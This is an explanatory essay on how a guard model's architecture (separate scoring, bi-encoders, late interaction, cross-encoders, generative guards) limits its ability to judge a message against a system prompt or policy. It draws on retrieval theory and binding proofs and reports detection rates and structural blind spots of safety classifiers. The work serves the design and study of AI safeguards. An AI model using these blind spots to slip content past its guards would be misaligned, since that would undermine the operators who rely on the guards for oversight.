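# How guard model architecture shapes what relational safety judgments it can make

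## Guard models, and judgments that depend on two texts at once

A guard model is a classifier that runs alongside an AI system and decides whether to allow a prompt, a response or an action. It only reads text and returns a verdict, often naming the rule that the text breaks. Operators (the companies and agencies that build products on a language model) like guards partly because they can retrain or replace one without changing the large model.

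Guards are usually either input guards, which read the user's message before the main model does, or output guards, which read the response before the user does. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran with NVIDIA, gives reasons for using both. An input guard can block a request early, which saves the cost of running the main model, while an output guard can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. Either guard may make the user wait while it checks the text. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that Uber runs on both sides of its customer-facing agents, which are AI systems that can call tools such as a booking service. The guard had to respond in less than 100 milliseconds, and the deployed model takes a median of 95.

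Designers also choose what the guard reads. *UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lists the options as a user request, an assistant response, a whole dialogue or the record of an agent's tool calls, judged against either a fixed list of harms or a policy that the operator supplies. A guard may also receive the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the main model.

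### One text or two

Some verdicts are single-text judgments, which a guard can make from one text using a standard fixed in advance. For example, nearly every operator wants to block a request for help building a pipe bomb, and a guard can do so from the request alone.

A request for a Python program is routine for a coding assistant but out of bounds for a chatbot that answers questions on healthcare policy. The message is the same in both cases, but the right verdict changes with the system prompt. A judgment is relational if its verdict can change when one of two texts is replaced and the other stays the same. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) built a guard for Singapore's government that makes such judgments. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* defines the task as a function F(S, U) of the system prompt S and the user's message U, which equals 1 when U is off-topic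 relative to S.

The pair can also be content and a written policy, a document and the user's task, or a response and its request (a guard that judges the last pair is an exchange classifier). *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that four classifiers that read only the prompt reached an F1 of 0.53 to 0.54 at predicting whether the exchange was safe. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe items that the guard flags). So the prompt alone is not enough to judge whether the exchange is safe, though this result does not show how well the response alone would predict it.

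A guard model can be good at recognising risky content but poor at judging it against a particular policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested image guards and found some that often recognised risky content but did not consistently change their verdict on the same image when the policy changed.

ShieldGemma accepts a guideline along with the content, so its architecture allows a relational verdict, although *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) describes both it and Llama Guard, two widely used guards, as treating safety as a property of text in isolation. Accepting a guideline doesn't establish that ShieldGemma's training taught it to follow an unusual one. The comparison by Artificial Analysis could not have settled that question, because the firm wrote one broad policy for each model of this type, kept it unchanged across all 7,232 prompts and left every response slot empty. A guard's benchmark score is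 weak evidence of what its architecture can represent, because the score also depends on what the guard learned in training and what the benchmark tested.

The Uber work shows how much the second text matters when the model stays the same. Pal and colleagues built a test around four agents, for office work, Slack, banking and travel. In 288 cases they took a request that is perfectly valid for one agent and addressed it to another. They then varied what the classifier read about the agent:

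| What the classifier read about the agent | Attacks caught | Out-of-scope turns caught |
|---|---|---|
| A generic description | 92.6% | 57.3% |
| A list of forbidden intents | 87.2% | 14.5% |
| A list of permitted intents | at least 96.8% | 83.3% |
| The same list, reworded after a look at the errors | at least 96.8% | 93.5% |

Attacks are mostly recognizable whichever assistant receives them. But a classifier needs a statement of the assistant's job to recognize that a flight booking sent to a bank's assistant is out of scope. The last two rows somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because the test labels are based on the same list of permitted intents that the classifier received. The drop to 14.5% is harder to dismiss.

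### Vectors and attention

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and revises these vectors layer by layer. An embedding is a vector that summarizes a token or a whole text. To embed a whole text, designers commonly average the token vectors or take the one at a designated position. Training pushes the embeddings of texts that belong together towards the same direction. The usual measure of how closely two embeddings agree is their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

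Attention is the step through which tokens affect one another. For every token, the model computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it takes the dot product of *i*'s query with each token's key, scales the results and converts them into weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted average of the value vectors. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the dimension of the key vectors and softmax is the conversion into weights. In "do not take two tablets", the vector for "take" can therefore include information from "not".

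Ordinary self-attention works only within one sequence. If the model processes the system prompt and the message separately, tokens in one cannot affect tokens in the other. The five designs below differ in when the two texts interact and how rich that interaction is.

### Five designs, from least interaction to most

**Separate scoring** gives each text its own risk score and then combines the scores, by a sum, a threshold or an "either one flags" rule. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes commercial moderation services and small classifiers as computing a score for a text and blocking the text if the score is above a threshold. Because a system prompt never changes between messages, an operator can store its score and score only the new message.

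**A bi-encoder** (also called a dual encoder) turns each text into a vector separately and compares the vectors, usually by dot product. The design comes from search engines. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that a search system can encode its whole collection in advance, so a new query needs only one pass through the encoder and some fast arithmetic. A guard can do the same with its rules or system prompts. But because the encoder compresses each text into one vector without seeing the other text, fine-grained dependencies between them can be lost. The poly-encoder, a hybrid that Shah and colleagues also cover, reduces this problem by keeping several vectors for one text and using the other text's vector to weight them.

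**Late interaction** also encodes the texts separately, but keeps one vector per token. *ColBERT* (2020) introduced the standard form. For each token of the query, find the document token whose vector matches it best, and add up these best matches:

score(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The comparison has no trainable parameters, so all the learned parameters are in the encoders. *ColBERTv2* (2021) encodes every passage offline and only the query at search time, so it still avoids re-encoding passages for each query. But a 500-token policy needs 500 stored vectors, whereas a bi-encoder needs one. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which applies the method to document images, reports the added storage and delay as drawbacks.

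**A cross-encoder** joins the two texts into one sequence, with a separator between them. Every token can influence every other at every layer, which *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) calls all-to-all interaction and contrasts with ColBERT's single late comparison. The vectors for the system prompt therefore depend on the message, so the model must recompute them for each new message. This makes cross-encoders impractical for searching large collections, because ranking a million documents takes a million passes.

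A guard often has only one system prompt and one message to compare, so it needs only one pass. On an older graphics card, Chua and colleagues' guard with separate encoders handled 2,216 pairs a minute, and their cross-encoder handled 1,919. Computing time decides much in search, but it matters for a guard mainly when the guard must check each message against many rules one by one.

**A generative guard** is a language model that reads policy and content together and writes its verdict as text. *LPG* (2026) formally defines the input as the content x and a policy document P = {p₁, …, p_K}, and the output as a string such as "safe" or "unsafe, policy 3". Some generative guards write out their reasoning before the verdict, and each token of that reasoning can draw on both texts and on the reasoning so far. This allows more interaction than a single pass does, but each written token requires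 another pass.

The operator can still reuse some computation if the policy comes before the message. In the usual generative model, tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so the policy's internal representation does not depend on the message that follows it. The operator can compute that representation once and store it, but would have to recompute it for each new message if the message came first.

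Reading inputs jointly allows a guard to detect a relation between them but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) used sets of images that are harmless individually but harmful in combination. When models received each set joined into a single image, Llama Guard 4 caught 9% of the harmful combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, caught 71%. Both received all the images together, so separate reading can't explain the gap. The most plausible explanation is a difference in scale and training.

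### Encoder or decoder is a different question

Discussions of guard models often confuse whether a model is an encoder or a decoder with whether it takes in two texts as one sequence or as two. In an encoder, in the narrow sense, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it. In a decoder, each token attends only to earlier ones, which suits the model to writing text. Either kind of model can take in two texts as one sequence or as two.

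Encoders and decoders can each read the two texts jointly or separately, and all four combinations exist. *GLiGuard* (2026) is an encoder that reads jointly, with the task definitions, label names and label descriptions in the same sequence as the text it judges. In a comparison with decoder-based models 23 to 90 times its size, it came within 1.7 F1 points of the strongest guard on prompts. Ordinary embedding models in the BERT family are encoders that read separately. Generative guards are decoders that read jointly.

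The fourth combination, a bi-encoder built on a generative language model, is less familiar. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes one example, CLM-8B from Stanford and NVIDIA, which chooses among possible actions. Its designers froze the backbone, Qwen3-8B, made its attention bidirectional, and trained one small module to produce a vector for the situation and another for each action. The model never processes the situation and an action in the same sequence, so the action vectors can be cached. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) therefore classifies CLM-8B as a bi-encoder, and the decision models Jev and Laya as cross-encoders.

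Nor does a decoder have to write anything. Pham and colleagues start from a generative guard, take the vectors of its last layer, pool them into one and attach a linear classifier that returns a probability of "unsafe". The result reads everything jointly, has a decoder inside and produces no text. (Reward models, which score a response to a prompt during the training of language models, commonly have the same build.)

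### A tutor, a pharmacy and two questions

Suppose an operator runs two assistants: a homework tutor whose system prompt allows only questions about fractions, and a pharmacy assistant whose system prompt allows only questions about medicines. Each receives a question about fractions and a question about doses.

| | Question on fractions | Question on doses |
|---|---|---|
| Homework tutor | allowed | violation |
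| Pharmacy assistant | violation | allowed |

This is a small crossed test, which pairs the same texts in different combinations so that neither text alone predicts the label. Each prompt and each question occurs once with each verdict.

Now try separate scoring. Let a(T) and a(P) be the scores of the tutor's and the pharmacy's prompts, and b(F) and b(D) the scores of the questions on fractions and on doses. The guard flags a pair when the sum of its two scores exceeds a threshold t. Add up the sums for the two violations, then for the two allowed pairs:

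- violations: [a(T) + b(D)] + [a(P) + b(F)]
- allowed: [a(T) + b(F)] + [a(P) + b(D)]

Both lines contain the same four numbers, so the totals are equal. But a correct guard must put each violation above t, which makes the first total greater than 2t, and each allowed pair at or below t, which makes the second total at most 2t. No choice of scores satisfies both conditions. Weighting the scores or using a better scorer does not help, because each text still gets a single number.

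Replacing the sum with another rule does not help if, under that rule, a higher score can turn "allow" into "flag" but never the reverse. For the question on doses, swapping the tutor's prompt for the pharmacy's must change the verdict from violation to allowed, so the pharmacy's prompt must have the lower score, a(P) < a(T). For the question on fractions, the same swap must change the verdict from allowed to violation, which requires a(P) > a(T). These two requirements contradict each other, whatever scores the questions get. The argument covers "either one flags", "both must flag", taking the larger of the two scores, and every other rule that treats the scores as amounts of risk.

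Such a guard can get at most three of the four cells right. On a balanced test of this kind, that is 75% accuracy, which might look like the score of a decent guard with room for improvement.

A bi-encoder solves the problem with one-dimensional vectors. It encodes the tutor's prompt and the question on fractions as +1, and the pharmacy's prompt and the question on doses as −1. The dot product is then the product of two numbers, which is +1 for the tutor with fractions and the pharmacy with doses, and −1 for the two mismatches. Allowing positive products and flagging negative ones classifies all four pairs correctly.

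The extra power comes from multiplying the two numbers, since separate scoring also stored one number per text. Multiplication lets the prompt's number reverse what the message's number implies. The +1 for the fractions question counts as a match under one prompt and a mismatch under the other, whereas a "risk" score can't change direction with the prompt.

### From the toy case to measurements

Older work on hateful memes also shows the difference between encoding separately and scoring separately. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) collected memes in which the insult comes from the combination of image and caption, such as "love the way you smell today" over a picture of a skunk. For hateful memes, they looked for a replacement image or caption that makes the meme harmless, such as a picture of roses instead of the skunk. They scored models by AUROC, the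 percent chance that a random hateful meme ranks above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50. A text model alone reached 69.0, and averaging its score with an image model's raised this only to 69.3. The best of their models that process image and text jointly reached 75.4.

The proof above does not strictly apply to these memes. A skunk with the smell caption is hateful, and changing either the image or the caption makes the meme harmless. These cases fill three cells of a table, and a sum can get all three right. The failure of averaging on this test is therefore an empirical result that the proof did not guarantee.

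Kumar and Nandakumar (2022), in *Hate-CLIPper*, also kept the encoders separate but changed how their outputs were combined. They took the image and text encoders of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, multiplied the two output vectors number by number, and passed the result to a small classifier. This scored 85.8, ten points above the best joint reader of 2020. CLIP is a far stronger starting point than the 2020 models had, so the result doesn't show that separate encoding is better than joint reading. *Hate-CLIPper* also compared ways of combining the vectors while using the same encoders. With the shallowest classifier, placing the vectors side by side scored 79.9 and multiplying them scored 85.5. Deeper classifiers raised the side-by-side score to 83.8, presumably because extra layers can learn some of the interaction that multiplication provides directly.

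For text guards, the nearest real counterpart to the tutor and the pharmacy is the off-topic test of Chua and colleagues, with 17,201 synthetic pairs of system prompt and message:

| Guard | AUROC | F1 (off-topic) |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder, cosine similarity, no task training | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Late interaction (ColBERT), no task training | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Cross-encoder, no task training | 0.73 | 0.68 |
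| Separate encoders, trained on the task | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Cross-encoder, trained on the task | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o Mini, asked to classify | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Without training on the task, models that allow more interaction between the two texts have lower AUROC, contrary to what one might expect. The cross-encoder had been trained to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and an on-topic question does not mean the same thing as a system prompt. Training it on the task raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.99, matching the trained guard with separate encoders.

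Two details limit what the near-tie at the top shows. The guard with separate encoders is not a pure bi-encoder, because it adds cross-attention between its two branches before the final classifier. The generator also wrote new on-topic and off-topic messages for each system prompt, so the test doesn't pair the same message with different prompts. A request for a Python program is probably off-topic under most of the prompts, and a guard could learn much of the distinction between on-topic and off-topic from the message alone.

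Roitman and Shah and colleagues agree that joint reading is more accurate when there are few pairs to compare. The toy example suggests why: the one-number bi-encoder worked because both encoders had kept the topic, the only property that mattered. If the operator adds a rule about tone, or about whose account a request concerns, the message's vector must already contain that property too, in a fixed number of dimensions, and nobody may have trained the encoder to keep it. A cross-encoder processes the new rule together with the message, so it can still use the message's original words to apply the rule.

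## Document retrieval: what the LIMIT test showed about separate encoders

Search engineers have studied more closely than guard designers how much information one vector can hold, because large search engines depend on vectors computed in advance.

### A brief history of retrieving and reranking

The main designs appeared within about two years. In 2019 Nogueira and Cho used BERT, a language model from Google, as a cross-encoder to reorder search results. Sentence-BERT, a bi-encoder from the same year, could find the closest pair among 10,000 sentences in 10,000 passes through the model, while a cross-encoder needs about 50 million. Poly-encoders and ColBERT followed as compromises between the two designs.

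Search engines use both designs in sequence, a pipeline that *Autoregressive Ranking* (Rozonoyer, You and colleagues, 2026) describes as standard practice. A bi-encoder picks a shortlist from the whole collection, and a cross-encoder then reads the query together with each document on the shortlist. If the shortlist has 100 documents, the cross-encoder runs 100 times, however large the collection is. According to Shah and colleagues, designers also train bi-encoders to imitate the judgments of cross-encoders.

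The cross-encoder can't recover a document that the bi-encoder left off the shortlist. Researchers therefore measure the first stage by recall@k, the share of relevant documents in the top k results.

### How many dimensions a table of judgments needs

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked whether there are sets of documents that a bi-encoder cannot return together for any query. They represent relevance as a table with a row for each query, a column for each document, and entries of +1 for "relevant" and −1 for "not relevant". The bi-encoder's dot products form a table of the same shape. If each vector has d numbers, that table has rank at most d, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same d rows. The sign-rank of the relevance table is the lowest rank of any table of numbers whose signs all match it.

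Take four documents and four queries, where each query has exactly one relevant document. Put the documents at the four compass points of a circle and point each query's vector at its own document. The dot product is 1 for the right document, 0 for its two neighbours and −1 for the one opposite. Now subtract 0.5 from every score:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
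| Query 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Query 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Query 3 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Query 4 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the relevant documents have positive scores. The matrix of dot products has rank 2 because the vectors are two-dimensional, and subtracting a constant raises the rank by at most 1. The sign-rank is therefore at most 3, and is in fact exactly 3, although the table of +1s and −1s has rank 4.

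Weller and colleagues proved that the number of dimensions a bi-encoder needs is either the sign-rank or one less. In the example, two dimensions are enough if the threshold can be 0.5. A table's sign-rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any fixed number of dimensions, there is a set of relevance judgments that no bi-encoder of that size can reproduce.

This is a statement about the worst case, and it ignores precision. The circle also works for a million documents, but the right document would then beat its neighbour by about 0.00000000002, which is too little for the 32-bit numbers that computers commonly use. A later version of the paper therefore requires a margin m: relevant documents must score at least m above the threshold, and irrelevant ones at least m below it. If a bi-encoder must be able to return every possible set of k documents out of n, the bound is

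d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Each set needs its own query vector, the margin keeps these vectors apart, and only so many separated vectors fit on a sphere of a given dimension.

In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) tightened the result. When n is much larger than k, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), and achieving a margin of that order requires a dimension proportional to k log(n/k). This logarithmic growth in n helps explain why vectors of about a thousand numbers can serve collections of billions of documents.

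### How Weller and colleagues built LIMIT

LIMIT is a search test designed to have as many different combinations of relevant documents as possible. Each document names an invented person and lists fewer than 50 things they like. Each query asks who likes one thing, such as quokkas, and exactly two people do. Weller and colleagues generated the likes with Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept 1,850 after removing duplicates and overlaps.

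The LIMIT test uses 46 people as answers because they form 1,035 pairs, just above the 1,000 queries planned. Almost every pair is therefore the correct answer to some query. The full version places these 46 profiles among 50,000, and the small version contains only the 46.

The table shows recall in percent, with each bi-encoder at its full size of 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. Picking two people at random in the small version would give a recall of 4.3%.

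| Model | Small version, recall@2 | Full version, recall@2 | Full version, recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embed (bi-encoder) | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embed (bi-encoder) | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| GritLM 7B (bi-encoder) | 38.4 | 2.4 | 12.9 |
| Promptriever 8B (bi-encoder) | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (late interaction) | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |
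| Gemini 2.5 Pro (joint reading) | 100 | not run | not run |

The bottom row shows the clearest measured gap between joint and separate reading, but the comparison isn't controlled. Weller and colleagues put all 46 profiles and all 1,000 queries into one prompt and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write out the answers, whereas a conventional cross-encoder would have scored one query and one profile at a time. Gemini is also a large general-purpose model, so part of its lead may come from scale.

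BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, giving rare words more weight, and uses no neural network. In effect, it represents each document as a vector with one dimension for every word in the vocabulary. This suits a test where the answer repeats the word in the question. When Weller and colleagues replaced the likes in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while Qwen3 Embed's fell by 39%. A guard that matched keywords would have the same trouble with paraphrases.

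### Why the bi-encoders failed

Weller and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to the vectors having too few dimensions, and larger vectors did score better in their tests. But one of their experiments suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. They ignored the text, gave each query and document its own vector, and adjusted the vectors directly until the scores were correct. Twelve dimensions were enough for the 46 documents in the small version of the test. They extrapolated from such runs to estimate that 1,024 dimensions could handle every pair among about 4 million documents.

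Two replies showed that even twelve dimensions are more than necessary. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, proved that the minimum dimension grows with k and does not depend on the number of documents. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, give a construction that needs 2k + 1 dimensions, which is five for LIMIT. It numbers the documents and gives document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). The query's vector holds the five coefficients of a polynomial, so its dot product with document j's vector is the polynomial's value at j. A polynomial of degree four can change sign four times, which is enough to make it positive at any two documents and negative at all the others. The margins are too small for a practical search engine (for 46 documents, the analysis by Bangachev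 and colleagues guarantees only about 0.00000001). Still, real models fail even though they have hundreds of times more dimensions than this construction needs.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the document vectors of existing encoders and computed the best possible query vector for each query by optimization. On LIMIT, these query vectors gave perfect recall, even with the document vectors of DistilBERT, a small and old model. So good query vectors exist, and the difficulty is in training an encoder to produce them from the words of a query. After training on 700 of the queries, Qwen3-Embedding-4B had a recall@2 of 100% on those queries and 6.8% on the 300 it had not seen. A late-interaction model with the same training scored 99.8% on the unseen queries.

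The 6.8% is an even weaker result than it appears, because the same 46 people are the answers to both the training and test queries. A model can learn to rank those 46 first for any query, and guessing among them would score 4.3%.

The same shortcut probably inflates a more encouraging result. S and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen3 bi-encoder on part of LIMIT and raised its recall@10 on held-out queries from about 1% to 40%, with recall@50 at 100%. Guessing among the 46 would give a recall@10 of 22% and a recall@50 of 100%. When they tested this model on a version of LIMIT with different likes, it found none of the right people in its top 100, compared with 7% before the training.

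S and colleagues also trained the bi-encoder on queries that name two likes, which raised its recall@2 to 28% on LIMIT and 22% on the version with different likes, well above what the shortcut could give. But the training made it worse at ordinary search, and its recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web passages, fell from 63% to 23%. Their late-interaction model, trained on LIMIT, scored at least 99.9% on both versions and lost about one point on MS MARCO.

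Weller and colleagues had concluded that unfamiliar data did not cause the failure, because training on likes that were not in the test raised recall@10 to only 2.8%. S and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar data was a major cause. The two-likes result supports the second conclusion, but recall was still only 28% on this simple task, so most of the failure remains unexplained.

LIMIT favors models that match a word in the query to the same word in a profile, as ColBERT's scoring rule does, so success on it doesn't show that late interaction is generally better. Wikum and colleagues also tested models on BRIGHT, a set of 12 search tasks with complex questions whose answers often share few words with them. Averaged over those tasks, the trained late-interaction model found 18% of the relevant documents for unseen queries, and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, a much larger model, found 25%. Applying a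 policy is often more like BRIGHT. For example, "Do not give investment advice" shares no important word with "Should I put my savings into Tesla?"

### Policy clauses in place of documents

We can apply the bound to a guard by treating each policy clause as a document and each message as a query, and counting a clause as relevant if the message breaks it. The table then has a row for every possible message but only K columns, one for each clause. Its rank is therefore at most K, so its sign-rank is also at most K, however many messages there are.

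In a simple construction for K clauses, the vector for clause j has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. Each message's vector has 1/√K in position j if the message breaks clause j and −1/√K if it doesn't, so its length is 1. The dot product of a message and a clause is then 1/√K for a violation and −1/√K otherwise. A guard with 14 harm categories needs 14 dimensions, and its scores are about 0.27 above or below zero, which is a comfortable margin. Many small encoders produce 384 dimensions, more than enough to represent all 16,384 combinations of broken and unbroken clauses.

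Capacity could constrain an operator with thousands of rules. But if each message breaks only a few, the construction of S and colleagues applies, and the dimension needed for a healthy margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Such an operator might use a bi-encoder to pick the clauses that seem relevant and a joint reader to apply them, as search engines do, though any clause the bi-encoder missed would go unenforced.

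Ranking documents is more demanding than retrieving them. Rozonoyer and colleagues proved that a bi-encoder able to put k relevant documents in any order needs at least ln(k!)/(2 ln k) dimensions, which is roughly k/2 when k is large. The minimum is 5 dimensions for 14 clauses and 428 for 1,000 clauses, which is more than a 384-dimensional encoder has. Few guards need to rank every clause by how badly a message breaks it, so this limit will rarely matter. Rozonoyer and colleagues also proved that an idealized language model that writes document identifiers token by token can produce any ranking with a hidden vector of fixed size. A generative guard names the broken clause in much the same way.

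The K-clause argument assumes that each clause has its own vector. It fails if the operator compresses a whole policy into one vector and wants the guard to handle any policy someone might write. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studies queries with m conditions, where a document must meet every condition but can meet each one in any of several ways. For example, an operator might require a reply to be in English or Malay and to cite a statute or a court ruling. The paper proves that, for a family of such queries, the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with m, while the total size late interaction needs grows only as a power of m.

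The construction shows why late interaction suits this kind of rule. It gives each condition its own query vector. Taking the best match among the document's vectors acts as an "or", because any one way of meeting the condition is enough. Adding up the best matches acts as an "and", because the total reaches its maximum only if every condition is met.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a shopping test from such queries, with 50,000 products. They used a model that can output either one vector or many from the same network and trained both outputs together, which removes most differences in scale and training. The multi-vector version still performed clearly better. A simpler remedy for a guard is to check each condition separately and combine the answers in ordinary code. Each condition then has its own vector again, and the K-clause argument applies.

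### New clauses and changed instructions

The vectors therefore have enough dimensions for a policy with a few rules. But the K-clause construction derives its vectors from the correct labels, while an encoder has to produce them from the text alone. When an operator adds a clause that the encoder never saw in training, the encoder may not produce a suitable vector for it, even if one exists.

Wikum and colleagues' results are the closest measurement of this risk. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, query vectors computed by optimization found more than 90% of the relevant documents. On BRIGHT, the two trained bi-encoders found 96% and 98% of the relevant documents for queries in their training data, but only 15% and 25% for new queries. These figures don't estimate a guard's error rate, because picking a few documents out of tens of thousands is much harder than deciding whether a message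 breaks one of five rules. BRIGHT also had only about 50 to 140 training queries per task, and a guard's developer can generate far more. Still, perfect performance on the clauses used in training is weak evidence of how well a guard will handle a new clause.

Wikum and colleagues also proved that more data won't necessarily fix this. They constructed a search task that a small neural network can solve perfectly, but that a learner can't learn efficiently if it has access only to averages over the training examples. Under certain conditions, this limit applies to gradient descent on batches of examples. In their task, changing one keyword in the query can change the whole set of relevant documents. The task is artificial, but policies also contain words, such as "except" and "unless", that can change which cases they cover.

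FollowIR, a 2024 search benchmark whose lead author was also Weller, is a closer counterpart to a changed policy. It keeps the query and documents the same, changes the instruction that defines relevance, and tests whether the ranking changes to match. A model that ignores the instruction can still do well on an ordinary search test. Two later benchmarks, mFollowIR and IFIR, extend the idea to other languages and to expert fields, respectively.

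Changing the instruction also makes the table of relevance judgments harder to represent, because the new instruction can group documents that no ordinary query would. Weller and colleagues measured this by how much the sets of relevant documents overlap between queries. Their overlap score was 0.59 for one part of FollowIR, at most 0.42 for three ordinary search datasets and 28 for LIMIT. By this measure, existing instruction tests are much closer to ordinary search than to LIMIT, so a lack of dimensions is probably not why a bi-encoder fails them.

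Promptriever, the best bi-encoder on LIMIT, is also the one trained to follow varied instructions. Its recall@2 on the small version was 54%, against 30% for E5-Mistral, a model of similar size with the same number of dimensions. Weller and colleagues suggest that training on varied instructions teaches a model to use more of its vector space. But the two models differ in other ways, and LIMIT uses the same instruction throughout, so the comparison is only weak evidence that training on many different policies would help a guard with separate encoders.

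## Role and negation: proofs and measurements of what a single vector loses

In the permission "Anna may send Ben's records to Carla", Anna is the sender, Ben is the person the records describe, and Carla is the recipient. The three names can be arranged in six ways, each giving a different permission with the same words, and a hospital might allow one and forbid the other five. Binding means linking each name to its role, or each property to the thing that has it. An encoder that fails at binding may record every name in the sentence but lose who may send whose records to whom.

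Many privacy rules have this form. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), a privacy test for language models, builds on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is acceptable depends on its sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as the subject's consent.

The simplest encoder adds up one fixed vector per word. Order does not affect a sum, so all six permissions get the same vector, and no comparison with another text can tell them apart. Attention lets a real encoder's vector for "Anna" reflect that the name comes before "may send", but that information may be lost when the encoder compresses the sentence into one vector.

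### Binding is possible in principle

The most detailed proofs concern models that match images with captions. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) studies bi-encoders such as CLIP, which score a match by the dot product of two unit vectors. A typical test gives the model a picture of a red car and a blue dog with two captions, the correct one and "a blue car and a red dog". The model passes if the binding margin, which is the correct caption's score minus the swapped caption's score, is positive.

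Kang and colleagues had argued in 2025 that no encoder of this kind could meet a reasonable list of requirements that included binding. Lo restated the requirements and proved that an encoder can meet them. The first is that each image must score higher with its own caption than with the caption of any other scene. Giving the image and its caption the same vector satisfies this, because a vector of length 1 has a dot product of 1 with itself and less than 1 with any other vector of length 1. The second is that each image must score higher with the objects it contains than with those it doesn't. This takes 2k dimensions for scenes of up to k objects, so CLIP's 512 dimensions are enough for scenes of up to 256 objects.

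Any proof that these encoders cannot bind therefore needs an extra assumption. Lo proved three limits, which rest on assumptions about how the encoder builds its vectors, what its training rewards, and how close together it keeps the vectors of similar texts.

### Nested phrases

Language puts phrases inside phrases, as in "the records that the patient asked the clinic to withhold". Lo analysed a classical way to pack such a structure into one vector. Each phrase has b parts. The encoder multiplies each part's vector, number by number, by a list of +1s and −1s that marks the part's role, adds up the results and rescales the sum to length 1. If one part changes completely, only one of b equal shares of the sum changes, so the effect on the whole phrase is 1/b as large. Every further level divides the effect by b again. Swapping two of the innermost parts at nesting depth D therefore leaves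 a margin of

m(D) = 2b^(−D)

With two parts per phrase, the margin is 1 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 0.25 at depth 3 and about 0.002 at depth 10.

Small margins get lost in noise because unrelated vectors overlap by chance, by roughly 1/√N in N dimensions. For 512 dimensions, Lo required a margin of ten times this noise, or 0.44, which only depths 1 and 2 reach. A much laxer standard allows between four and five levels. Each extra level needs b² times as many dimensions, where b is the number of parts in a phrase, so two-part phrases need four times as many.

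If every level reuses the same role markers, swapping certain parts doesn't change the sum at all, however many dimensions there are. For example, the first part of a second part and the second part of a first part get the same combined marker, because multiplication gives the same result in either order.

The exact formula assumes that the parts don't interfere with each other, and the finite-dimensional version depends on one estimate that Lo did not fully prove. More importantly, the limit covers only encoders that build vectors this way. A trained transformer might build them differently, so the formula doesn't predict how deeply a real text encoder can follow a policy's sub-clauses.

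### What contrastive training rewards

Contrastive training teaches an encoder to score a matching image-caption pair above a non-matching one. The non-matching captions usually come from other images in the same batch. If the alternative to "a red car and a blue dog" is a caption about a bowl of soup, the encoder can choose correctly from the words alone. It needs to bind each color to its object only when the alternative is a swapped caption, such as "a blue car and a red dog".

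Let π be the share of non-matching captions that are swaps. On a swap, a model that ignores the pairing gives both captions the same score, so its loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Even perfect binding can't reduce that loss below 0, so ignoring the pairing raises the average loss by at most π log 2, plus small terms for accidental swaps and for the other captions. If one non-matching caption in 10,000 is a swap, binding lowers the average loss by at most about 0.00007. Even binding everything backwards raises the average loss by only π times the average binding margin.

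This theorem holds for any scoring function, including a cross-encoder. A guard that reads its inputs jointly has access to the roles, but training does little to teach it to use them if the topic nearly always determines the label.

A stronger incentive improves accuracy on swaps but still leaves many errors. Lo cites a companion experiment on captioned photographs in which accuracy on swaps rose from 62% to 70% as π increased from 0 to 1, where every non-matching caption was a swap.

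### The ceiling from keeping similar texts together

Search and similarity tools need texts with similar content to lie close together. Lo expressed this requirement with a neutral caption that lists the words without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue". The correct and swapped captions must each have a dot product of at least 1 − δ with the neutral caption, where δ sets how far they may stray from it.

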